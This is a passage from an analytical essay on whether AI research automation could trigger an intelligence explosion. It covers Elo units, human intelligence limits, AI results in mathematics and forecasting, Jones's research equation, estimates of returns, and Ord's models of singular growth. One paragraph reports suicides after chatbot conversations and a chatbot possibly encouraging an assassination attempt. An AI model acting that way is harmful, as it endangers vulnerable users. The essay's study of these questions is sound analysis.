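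Their argument also counts against sceptics who cite AI mistakes as proof that AI lacks general intelligence. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but so do people, and we don't take optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that an AI has the range of abilities that a person with that score usually has.

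This is persuasive against a single number, but it weakens the first premise less than it seems to. An AI that beat people at every task we care about would score higher than them however we weighted the tasks. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly notes that its readers are smarter than a mouse, even though intelligence has many dimensions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will ever be better at everything, and expect people to keep some advantages as long as our architecture differs from that of machines. They may well be right, but the argument for an intelligence explosion needs only an AI that is far better than us at AI research and at whatever else brings power. Whether AI could become that capable in those areas is a narrower question, which we can ask without settling what intelligence is.

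### What chess ratings show about units

Even within a single field, the speed of progress depends on how we measure it. Chess players use the Elo system, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. Ignoring draws, a player rated d points above another has odds of 10^(d/400) to 1 of winning, so each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

Suppose a chess program starts level with a human champion who never improves, and gains 100 points a year:

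| Years | Rating lead | Odds in the program's favour | Expected share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Over the same twelve years of games, the rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the share of points levels off just below 100%. Someone could therefore cite these games as evidence of steady progress, an explosion or a plateau. How fast intelligence is growing depends on which units we choose, and none of these units is the correct one.

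The same problem affects the evidence about returns. Part of the apparent diminishing return from computing power in chess comes from the logarithm in the rating formula. Ratings rise linearly as computing power grows exponentially, which sounds like a poor return, but each doubling of computing power multiplies the odds of winning by a constant factor.

It is also a problem for Chalmers' picture of machines that each design a successor 10% more intelligent. Ten per cent more than an Elo rating of 2,700 is another 270 points. But since only differences between ratings matter, we could add 1,000 points to everybody's rating without changing any predictions, and then 10% would be 370 points. A percentage gain makes sense only on a scale with a real zero. Models of AI progress can avoid this problem by measuring something with natural units, such as the computation needed to reach a given level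 of ability, which can meaningfully be said to halve whatever we think about IQ.

### Are people a natural maximum?

Yudkowsky and others who share his view think it would be a strange coincidence if the limit of intelligence lay just above the human level. Neurons are slow, the brain has to run on a small share of the body's energy, and natural selection favoured reproductive success over mathematical ability. Another argument is that the first species clever enough to build a civilisation will do so long before natural selection has had time to make it much cleverer. We should therefore expect humans to be near the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation, which could be far below the maximum possible.

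This is a good reason to doubt that human intelligence is the maximum, but it doesn't establish how much higher intelligence could go. It also applies better to abilities like algebra, on which our ancestors spent almost no time, than to abilities like reading faces and spotting predators, which they practiced for a very long time.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) emphasize this difference in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, by many accounts the best human chess player ever, is superb compared with other people but poor compared with a program that is not particularly difficult to write. They conclude that humans in general are bad at chess and hadn't noticed because they had only each other to compare with. Co-author Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long dismissed predictions of an AI catastrophe,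 so support for this premise doesn't come only from doomers.

Goldfeder and colleagues don't think continued progress will lead to a general superintelligence. They expect specialised systems to beat general ones, citing the "no free lunch" theorem that no single learning method works best on every problem. But the theorem averages over all possible problems, including endless ones with no pattern, whereas the problems people care about share a lot of structure, so it doesn't rule out one system that beats us at everything we do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that the human brain is extremely general, because it could in principle learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with finite time and memory we can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

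Chess also offers a rough way to estimate how far the best people are from perfect play. A machine that wins every game might be only slightly better than its opponent, but the handicap needed to make the games even measures the gap. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, recounts that when computers first beat the human champion, one extra pawn for the human was enough to even the games. The handicap is now about 2.4 pawns. Progress toward the third pawn has been somewhat slower than toward the first two, though it is too early to call this a plateau.

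Alexander rounds the gap up to three pawns, about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. This suggests that people were far from the best possible play in a game they had studied intensively for centuries. But there may be a limit to chess skill, and it may not be vastly above the human level. Even a perfect player probably couldn't beat a grandmaster after starting without a queen.

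### Mathematics

Mathematics has given the clearest results, because a proof is either valid or not and chance plays no part. In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem open for 87 years about when one polynomial mapping can reverse another. Terence Tao, one of the best living mathematicians, used AI to help him understand the solution.

Around the same time, AI settled an important open question in quantum cryptography. The Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by mathematician Paul Erdős, have become almost routine for the best models. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, the study of how points, lines and shapes can be arranged.

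Human mathematicians had struggled with the Jacobian conjecture for decades, with paper, libraries and eventually computers. Irreducible error wasn't what held them back. Chollet could still say that the machines succeeded through speed, memory and the number of attempts, and that their conversion ratio is no better than a human's. He may be right, since a thousand copies of a model working for a month would do more than 80 years of continuous work. But the first premise is about ability, and an AI that can settle such problems has already gone well beyond us in this field, even if its conversion ratio is ordinary.

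The results don't automatically carry over to other fields. An AI can practise mathematics on endless problems and get immediate, reliable feedback from a proof checker, a program that verifies every step. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about the many human activities that have no such checker.

### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions specific enough to test. One is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They specified self-interest because earlier experiments had asked people to make only small sacrifices. In one, participants could donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without being persuaded by an AI.

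*AI is Not Normal Technology* treats this prediction as already failing. It cites a controlled 2025 study in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, tailored its arguments to the person it was debating and was more persuasive than humans most of the time. This is some evidence that persuasion can improve beyond the human level. But the prediction is about persuading people to act against their own interests, and people can change their minds in a debate without giving anything up.

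The critique also cites suicides that followed conversations with chatbots, and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, possibly after a chatbot had encouraged him. These cases are a serious warning about harm, but they don't show how AI compares with a trained human, or how often an AI that set out to talk people into something dangerous would succeed. A full test would have to persuade people to do something really bad for them, which few ethics committees would allow.

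### Geopolitical forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Forecasting is the field where a nearby ceiling seems most plausible, and regular contests now test for one.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest on live questions between its professional forecasters and AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. This is effectively a tie, because a gap at least this large would appear about 94% of the time if the two teams were equally good.

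The professionals' lead was 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, 8.9 in the fourth, and 17.7 and 20 in the first two quarters of 2025. By spring 2026 it had fallen to 1.25. Individual professionals still took the top four places on the combined leaderboard and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

Results on ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, are slightly more favourable to AI. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. On questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, a system from Cassi AI became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

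Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within weeks. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024 and that the forecasters worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams that discuss and update their forecasts. The institute had itself warned that the comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. Good Judgment has an obvious commercial interest, but its criticisms of the benchmark are fair. They don't apply to the Metaculus contest, which uses fresh human forecasts and still shows a near tie.

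Good Judgment's other complaint is that an AI can score well by copying the market. An earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August, including the superforecasters, reliably beat the market price it was given, once the analysis allowed for the number of tests. The market price may be close to the best anyone can do, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or the benchmark may need many more questions to detect a modest advantage.

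de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, judges that language models are now close to the best humans on social and political questions, though a year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete. He works with an AI forecasting company, which is a reason for some caution, but the contest results also support his view.

None of this refutes the prediction that AI wouldn't get meaningfully ahead of people, so *AI is Not Normal Technology* was too quick to say that it was "already being falsified". So far AI has matched people, and both sides expected it to at least come close. The bots should now stall at about the human level if people are near the limit, and keep improving if they aren't. The change between spring and summer was too small to show which is happening.

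Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%. He concedes that the other side has some evidence. In a 2010 study of American football games and film revenues, prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6%. But sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to make matches even, so games are unusually hard to predict. The football markets' Brier score was only about 0.04 better than that of someone who always says 50%, compared with 0.13 better for the professionals on Metaculus.

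Alexander then estimates how much better a perfect forecaster could be. He takes three past advances, including the three-pawn gap in chess, and asks what an equally large step beyond the best human forecasters would look like. If a prediction market gives a 50% chance to something that will happen, the best possible AI would give it 54% to 62% on average, depending on the comparison. He calls this napkin maths, and the range depends heavily on analogies that might not hold. But the estimate does show that a forecaster could be as far ahead of us as chess engines are and still look fairly unimpressive on any one question. The advantage would be very valuable to an investor or a general who made thousands of decisions with it.

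Some human error in forecasting can clearly be reduced. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander notes that top forecasters, human and artificial, have underestimated AI progress every year. One of his examples is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of that year. Bad luck could explain one such miss, but chance errors fall in both directions. A better forecaster could correct for errors that keep falling in the same direction.

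AI can also still improve at conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what would happen if somebody took a particular action. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions, and the experts he spoke to thought it still trailed the best superforecasters. This weakness matters more than the leaderboards suggest, because anyone who wants to change the world, and not just predict it, has to compare what would happen under different plans.

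### More thinking without better thinking

Suppose Chollet is right and the quality of AI's thinking levels off near ours. The economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2026 that AI could change a great deal anyway, because it combines something like human intelligence with the ordinary advantages of computers. A company that wants more AI workers can build another data centre, whereas the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. A machine can also take in far more information at once than any person, and faster.

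One of Smith's examples is the German firm Zeiss, which makes extremely precise mirrors for chipmaking machines. Rivals can't easily copy the mirrors because the know-how consists of many small tricks spread across the workforce, and nobody has written them all down. An AI that watched every worker and sensor in a factory might put this knowledge together and then suggest and test improvements, without being cleverer than the engineers.

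Smith also suggests that some regularities may be too complex for people to grasp but still learnable by machines. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules that would let a computer hold a conversation, and then large language models learned to do it from examples, without anyone finding the rules. Turbulent air or national economies might be similar. This is speculative, and language was a favourable case because people had already written down an enormous amount of it, while most things have no comparable record. But if Smith is right about even a few fields, Chollet is wrong that groups of people with ordinary tools can get most of the same benefits.

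How far a large number of attempts can make up for their lower quality depends on the task. In the Metaculus contest, the ten best bots almost tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind them. The weaker forecasts made the average less accurate, and nobody could be sure which ones to ignore until the events had happened. In mathematics, a proof checker can identify the one attempt that works, so the failed attempts waste only computing time.

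## Do ideas get harder to find faster than AI researchers multiply?

If each improvement takes more work to find than the last, an AI company could keep doubling its automated workforce and still see progress slow down. The argument for runaway self-improvement therefore needs its third premise, that each gain in ability yields enough further gain to keep the loop going. Yudkowsky defended that premise with evidence from evolution and chess, and Chalmers built it into his proportionality thesis. Economists have a standard equation for how the rate of progress depends on the number of researchers and the difficulty of finding new ideas, and several groups have recently tried to estimate its parameters for AI.

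### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 as part of a theory of how research drives economic growth:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. For AI it usually means algorithmic efficiency, so A doubles when a company can reach the same ability with half the computation. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that represents how productive each researcher is.

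The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number multiplies the rate by only about 1.4, because some researchers unknowingly work on the same idea and others spend their time coordinating.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team improves A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves that percentage, so a team improving efficiency by 40% a year would slow to 20% and then to 10%. With any β above 0, progress fades unless the number of researchers keeps growing. According to Jones, progress hasn't faded because better technology has supported a larger population, which includes more researchers.

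The evidence that β is above zero is strong. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues collected much of it in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), and their best-known case is Moore's law. They found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry needed about 18 times as much research to keep transistor counts doubling on schedule (recounted by the philosopher David Thorstad in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, 2024).

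Thorstad gives similar figures from other fields. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised spending on farm research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Findings like these are the main reason economists doubt that research can keep speeding itself up for long.

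### When the researchers are software

Once an AI company has automated its research, making its AI more efficient gives it more researchers, whereas a better chip doesn't add engineers to a chip company's staff. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. AI models working on research tasks for up to eight hours produced about 500,000 tokens each. If models were as good as expert researchers and needed no more computing power than today's, OpenAI's chips could therefore do the work of about 20 million people. Chan and colleagues say this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

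Halving the computation per token would double that workforce, so L = C × A, where C is the company's computing power. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the company buys no more chips, δC^λ is just a constant, k, and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 1 + λ − β. (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* derives the same equation but calls the exponent r, a letter that most other papers use for something else.)

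Suppose efficiency has just doubled, with λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5. The workforce has doubled too, which makes research 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as fast. But ideas have become harder to find, so a given percentage improvement takes 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as much work. The speedup outweighs the extra work, so the next doubling takes 81% as long as the last one. If β were 1.1, the extra work would outweigh the speedup, and the next doubling would take 23% longer than the last one.

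Progress therefore accelerates when λ is larger than β. Economists usually write this as a ratio, r = λ/β, with the threshold at 1. The ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is 2, doubling the effort doubles efficiency twice, which gives four times as many AI researchers. If r is 0.5, it gives only 1.4 times as many, and each round adds less than the one before.

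The difference becomes large quite suddenly. Suppose that efficiency starts at 1 and grows at a rate that would triple it in a year if the rate held, which is close to common estimates of the historical pace. Suppose also that λ is 1, so that the three columns below correspond to an r of 0.67, 1 and 2:

| Months | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
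| 12 | 2.4 | 3 | 4.9 |
| 18 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 32 |

By month 18, efficiency in the left-hand column is growing by a factor of only 1.8 a year. In the right-hand column it is doubling every six weeks, and the equation would reach infinity in month 22, so it must stop holding before then. But after six months the three cases are still hard to tell apart, because measurements of algorithmic progress are much too rough to distinguish 1.6 from 1.9. We could therefore be well into an acceleration before efficiency data confirmed it.

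The equation also shows that falling research productivity doesn't rule out accelerating progress. Between 1971 and 2014, Moore's law delivered about 21 doublings while research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, so r was about 5. Moore's law is the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, yet its r was far above 1. If chips could have done all the research on better chips, with no factories to build, progress would have accelerated even though research productivity fell 18-fold.

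This figure makes the case for an explosion look somewhat stronger than it is. Bloom and his colleagues measured research in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people, and Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower when only labour grows. Still, a sceptic has to show that ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, and that workforce could grow very fast. The number of US researchers took seven decades to increase a hundredfold. According to Chan and colleagues, a fully automated workforce could grow that much in months or years, even at the current pace of efficiency improvements.

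### Estimates for AI software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this framework to AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper among studies which find that, as in older industries, progress in AI software slows down when the number of researchers is fixed. Any acceleration has to come from the growing AI workforce, so it depends on r.

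The most quoted estimates now come from the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, looked at computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They approximated research effort by the number of published papers, and measured its results using earlier estimates of how quickly the computation needed for a given performance had fallen.

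When effort and efficiency both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If effort, measured by the number of papers, grew tenfold while efficiency grew twentyfold, r would be about 1.3. The actual method was more elaborate because it had to produce a range of plausible values from very little data. The central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9.

Language models had the highest estimate and the only 90% range entirely above 1 (1.07 to 3.21). The ranges for the other two fields were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. So the paper counts favour acceleration, but in two of the three fields they are also compatible with a fizzle.

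Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort at one company, OpenAI. From 2022 to 2025, a weighted average of its staff and computing power rose slightly more than threefold a year, while algorithmic efficiency for language models roughly tripled each year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives an r of about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues do a similar calculation with more recent sources, in which effort and efficiency both triple each year, and get exactly 1.

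These estimates are so close to the threshold that small changes in the data can reverse the conclusion. The growth of efficiency is especially uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for the main training phase of small models, to tenfold a year, for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples each year, those figures imply r values of about 0.4 and 2.1.

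The estimates are also biased in both directions. Counts of language papers or OpenAI employees leave out important ideas that language models borrowed from computer vision and academic research. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including academia would raise r, because effort there has grown more slowly than at the companies. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better tool use.

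The historical software gains, however, came during a huge expansion of computing power. Some algorithms work much better in large models than in small ones, so bigger computers may account for part of the apparent return to research. Chan and colleagues conclude that r would be lower with a fixed or slowly growing stock of chips. A separate worry is that researchers without enough chips couldn't test their ideas, which could push the effective return well below 1.

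An even more basic problem is that nobody is sure what A should measure. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running a model, but existing estimates of r use the cost of training one. We don't know whether research has similar returns in both cases.

Neither measure captures intelligence directly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the standard model a "labour explosion" because it models growth in the amount of AI labour. It treats the model as something like a lower bound, because the company could also use its AI researchers to make smarter AI, and presumably would when that was the better choice. Ho and Whitfill are less sure whether accounting for intelligence would raise or lower the estimated return. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would contribute very little to research, so greater intelligence might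 be worth far more than greater numbers. But intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency, which would lower the estimate.

An r above 1 looks quite plausible for language models, but the evidence is too weak to support a forecast. Ho and Whitfill would rather see experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover.

### A tenfold pace in 17 months

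Chan and colleagues calculate how much progress would speed up if the central estimates were right and no other bottleneck appeared. They average the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then makes progress about 31% faster, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After eight or nine doublings, about 17 months in, progress is ten times as fast as it is today.

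The timeline starts only when AI has taken over all AI research, and most of the acceleration comes late. The first 17 months bring eight and a half doublings of efficiency, which would take a little over three years at today's pace. That is fast but imaginable. By the end, however, efficiency is doubling every two weeks.

The 17-month figure is less certain than the estimate of r behind it. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, even though duplicated effort should make the gain smaller. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic and say the data can't be used to estimate the two exponents separately. They hope the ratio is more reliable, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between the exponents. Halving both leaves r unchanged but increases the time to reach the tenfold pace to about 32 months.

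The calculation may also be wrong in the opposite direction, because it starts at today's pace. A company that had just gone from thousands of human researchers to millions of equally good AI ones would presumably speed up from the first day.

How much progress would speed up depends on how many researchers can usefully work at once. In Jones's equation, going from 10 million to 20 million researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, would have to wait for experiments to finish, and that some discoveries have to come before others. Economists developed the equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, so nobody has tested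 it under anything like these conditions.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a forecast needs to account not only for r but also for how quickly technology improves our ability to use large amounts of research effort at once. It still concludes that automated research will "probably produce a technological explosion", but argues that the usual evidence for the timing is incomplete. The 17-month figure is therefore best read as an illustration of how strong the feedback could be.

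### Thorstad's burden of proof

Thorstad thinks the case for an intelligence explosion rests on growth assumptions that its defenders haven't justified. Their argument requires rapid growth to continue while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, and rapid growth often doesn't last. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model extrapolated population growth to infinity in 2026. The United Nations has since projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

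Thorstad's best arguments are against the philosophers. Chalmers had defended the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. In Chalmers' view, Turing was only a little better than the average person at designing machines, yet he produced "a computer" instead of "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, before people had used up the easy ideas. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and still couldn't have designed a computer.

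Thorstad finds a similar gap in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom expressed the rate of improvement as the skilled effort that goes into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. He gave reasons to expect the difficulty to stay low. For instance, if the first human-level AI were a simulation of a human brain, engineers could quickly simplify it and make it run faster. Thorstad agrees that the first improvements might come quickly but sees no reason to think they would continue for long, and he notes that Bostrom himself expected diminishing returns in that case.

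These criticisms are convincing, but they apply less to the newer economic models. Thorstad argues that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many cycles of self-improvement. That is true, but the workforce also compounds over those cycles, and he doesn't compare the two. He acknowledges that some defenders already model ideas as getting harder to find. The history of chips shows that productivity can fall a long way while r stays well above 1.

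The argument also requires less growth than his target suggests. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually drop below 1, because AI will run into computational and physical limits. In their calculation, reaching the tenfold pace requires r to stay above 1 while efficiency rises about 360-fold. Cunningham and colleagues report a larger gain between 2019 and 2026, when better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700. But the number of researchers was growing rapidly then, and GPT-2 was an early model with many easy improvements left to find, so this doesn't show that the next 360-fold gain is available.

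Thorstad also objects that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. The largest chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. Part of this contrast depends on the choice of units, as it does with chess ratings. But even models based on efficiency require an estimate of how much more research an improved AI can do, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on that. On this point, the burden of proof is still on those who predict runaway self-improvement, as Thorstad argues.

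### Picking apples

The estimates of r come from periods when people did nearly all the research. Applying them to an automated workforce assumes that AI researchers would find the same kinds of ideas that people do. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes how that assumption could fail.

They compare research to picking apples. A person can reach every apple on the tree, while a robot is cheaper and faster but can reach only the lower branches. Suppose a tree has 100 apples and the robot can reach 60 of them. It picks all 60 in a week, and more robot labour after that yields nothing. If people were picking 10% of the remaining apples each week before the robot came, they now pick 10% of the 40 that are left. Progress jumps once and then continues at its old percentage rate.

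As an equation, with h for the share of apples within the robot's reach, x for human effort and y for robot effort:

share of apples left = h·e^(−ax−by) + (1 − h)·e^(−ax)

The constants a and b measure how quickly people and robots, respectively, find apples. Both kinds of effort use up the low apples, but only human effort appears in the term for the high ones. So more robot effort can never bring the total below the number of high apples that people haven't picked.

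Jones's equation can't represent this, because it adds all ideas together into a single A. Two companies could have equally efficient algorithms even if one has used up every idea its AI can find and the other hasn't started looking. In the apple-picking model, returns to human effort can hold steady while returns to AI effort collapse, so an r measured on people would be wrong for AI.

Some evidence from early 2026 fits this picture well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent work for about two days on a program that trains a small language model. The agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by 11%. Karpathy had missed them all, but most were adjustments to existing settings, and some just changed the random numbers the program started from.

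A public contest to train a GPT-2-level model as quickly as possible allows a more direct comparison. Contestants have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records since May 2024. Two of the AI contributions reduced the time by about 1.2% and 0.9%. Muon, a training method that a person developed during the contest, reduced it by 21%, and several large models have since been trained with it.

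AI has made bigger contributions elsewhere. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, sped up an important part of the training code for Gemini models by 23%. Another system beat the best human-written version of a program used in AlphaFold by more than 15%. Experts who had set that task called the solution "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". In both cases, the AI could test an idea with little compute and see immediately whether it worked. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to find fewer improvements in the main training phase of large models, where learning whether a change works at full scale takes a lot of compute.

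They estimate that an agent in March 2026 could advance a well-studied problem by as much as a professional could in a week, or in another passage a month. That imprecision matters less than their claim that the gains don't add up, so a second agent on the same problem wouldn't contribute another week's work. This would limit what the 20 million automated researchers could achieve, because many of them would be looking for ideas where others had already found them.

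The obvious reply is that AI models are becoming able to solve harder problems. Cunningham and Shetty quote Terence Tao as saying that AI had helped to solve about fifty of the Erdős problems and that some six hundred remained. Newer models have since made such problems almost routine, so many that looked hard were only slightly beyond the previous models' abilities. People also keep creating new problems that AI can solve easily. For example, once somebody has invented a method like Muon, an agent can tune it. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that their simple model leaves this out.

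They also describe how the process could sustain itself. When agents work on AI itself, the robot eats the apples and grows. Suppose it needs ten apples to grow tall enough for the next rung of branches. If each rung holds eight apples, the first rung's apples let it grow 0.8 of a rung, the apples from that growth let it grow another 0.64, and it stops after about five rungs in all. If each rung holds twelve, it keeps growing as long as the tree stays that dense. For real AI systems, Cunningham and Shetty's condition is that each doubling in the length of the tasks agents can complete must improve the agents' research enough to give the next generation more than one further doubling.

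This resembles the condition that r be above 1, but it depends on how many useful ideas lie just beyond the reach of current AI, which an average over decades of human research doesn't measure. Some areas certainly have limited room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a piece of code already runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum speed, no researcher can more than double its speed. They expect AI progress to come in spurts, which stall whenever the parts that AI can't yet improve begin to dominate the cost. We could test whether the spurts are growing by giving each new model the same well-optimised training program, with no human help, and checking whether it finds larger savings than the previous model did.

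## Could self-improvement have no limit?

In the sceptic's summary, doomers expect self-improvement to go on without end. One of the growth curves compared earlier, dA/dt = kA^p with p at 1.5, goes further and reaches infinity in a finite time. If efficiency starts growing at a rate that would triple it in a year, that time is about 1.8 years, or 22 months. The first doubling takes 6.4 months and each later one takes 71% as long as the one before (4.5 months, then 3.2, then 2.3), so infinitely many doublings fit into the 22 months.

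The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term "singular growth" for growth that would reach infinity at a finite date if the equation held throughout. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that any exponent above 1 produces such growth, while an exponent of exactly 1 does not. From the same starting rate, growth reaches infinity in about 9 years with an exponent of 1.1 and in about 91 years with an exponent of 1.01.

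Physicists treat an infinity in their equations as a sign that something the equations leave out must become dominant before that point. Ord suggests reading these models in the same way, and modellers don't treat such a date as a forecast. On Ord's reading, the model must stop being accurate at some point within the 22 months.

The point at which the model fails matters a great deal, because most of the curve's growth comes at the very end. Efficiency reaches 100 times its starting level 66 days before the infinite date, a million times about 16 hours before, and a trillion times in the last minute. If one person trusts the model up to a hundredfold gain and another trusts it up to a trillionfold gain, they would differ by only 66 days about the timing, but by a factor of ten billion about the result. A good fit to the early part of the curve can't show which of them is right.

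### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

It's tempting to assume that anything growing faster than exponentially must reach infinity at some date. That is true of equations of the form kA^p, but not of all equations. Ord's main counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A

Here the percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising as A rises, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. If A starts at 10, it is about 500 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and 10^20 after three. The number of digits in A grows exponentially, but A is finite at every date.

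To see whether an equation leads to infinity, we can add up the time that each small gain takes. If A grows at speed f(A), a small gain dA takes dA/f(A), so the whole climb takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

The total time is 1.8 years for the curve with p = 1.5, but it has no limit for A log A, so on that curve A never reaches infinity.

This equation could describe A researchers who learn a little from one another's work, so that each one's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of colleagues. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist with the Moore's law chart, preferred it to the equations that reach infinity. Ord quotes him as finding it hard to explain how "infinite knowledge" could come from a finite world.

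This is a narrow case, however, when growth follows a smooth equation. Moravec found that squaring the logarithmic factor brings the infinity back, and if ideas get even slightly harder to find, growth could fall below the range. Ord says he would have treated the case as a footnote if AI improved smoothly, but it doesn't.

### Improvement in steps

AI research proceeds in rounds: a company finishes a model, then uses it to build the next one. The generation time is how long one round takes. If the generation time stays constant, singular growth (growth that reaches infinity in a finite time) is impossible, however large the improvements are, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

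The growth can still be extremely fast. If A starts at 10 and each new model squares it, with a new model every six months, A is 10^16 after two years and has 1,025 digits after five, but it never becomes infinite. A mathematical model that treats research as continuous leaves out this restriction, because it lets each tiny improvement contribute to the next one immediately.

The only way to infinity is for the rounds themselves to get shorter. Ord proves exactly when that works. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the gains they bring. Growth is singular if and only if

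T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

If the first sum is infinite, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the second sum is finite, A stays below some fixed level even after infinitely many rounds. If the first sum is finite and the second is infinite, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and together they raise A above every fixed level.

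The rounds also have to shrink fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. If the first takes a year, the second half a year and the third a third of a year, the total time grows without limit, though it takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach ten years. If the rounds instead take a year, a quarter of a year, a ninth and a sixteenth, infinitely many fit into about 20 months. So machines could complete infinitely many rounds in a finite time if the nth generation were n² times as fast as the first, but not if it were only n times as fast.

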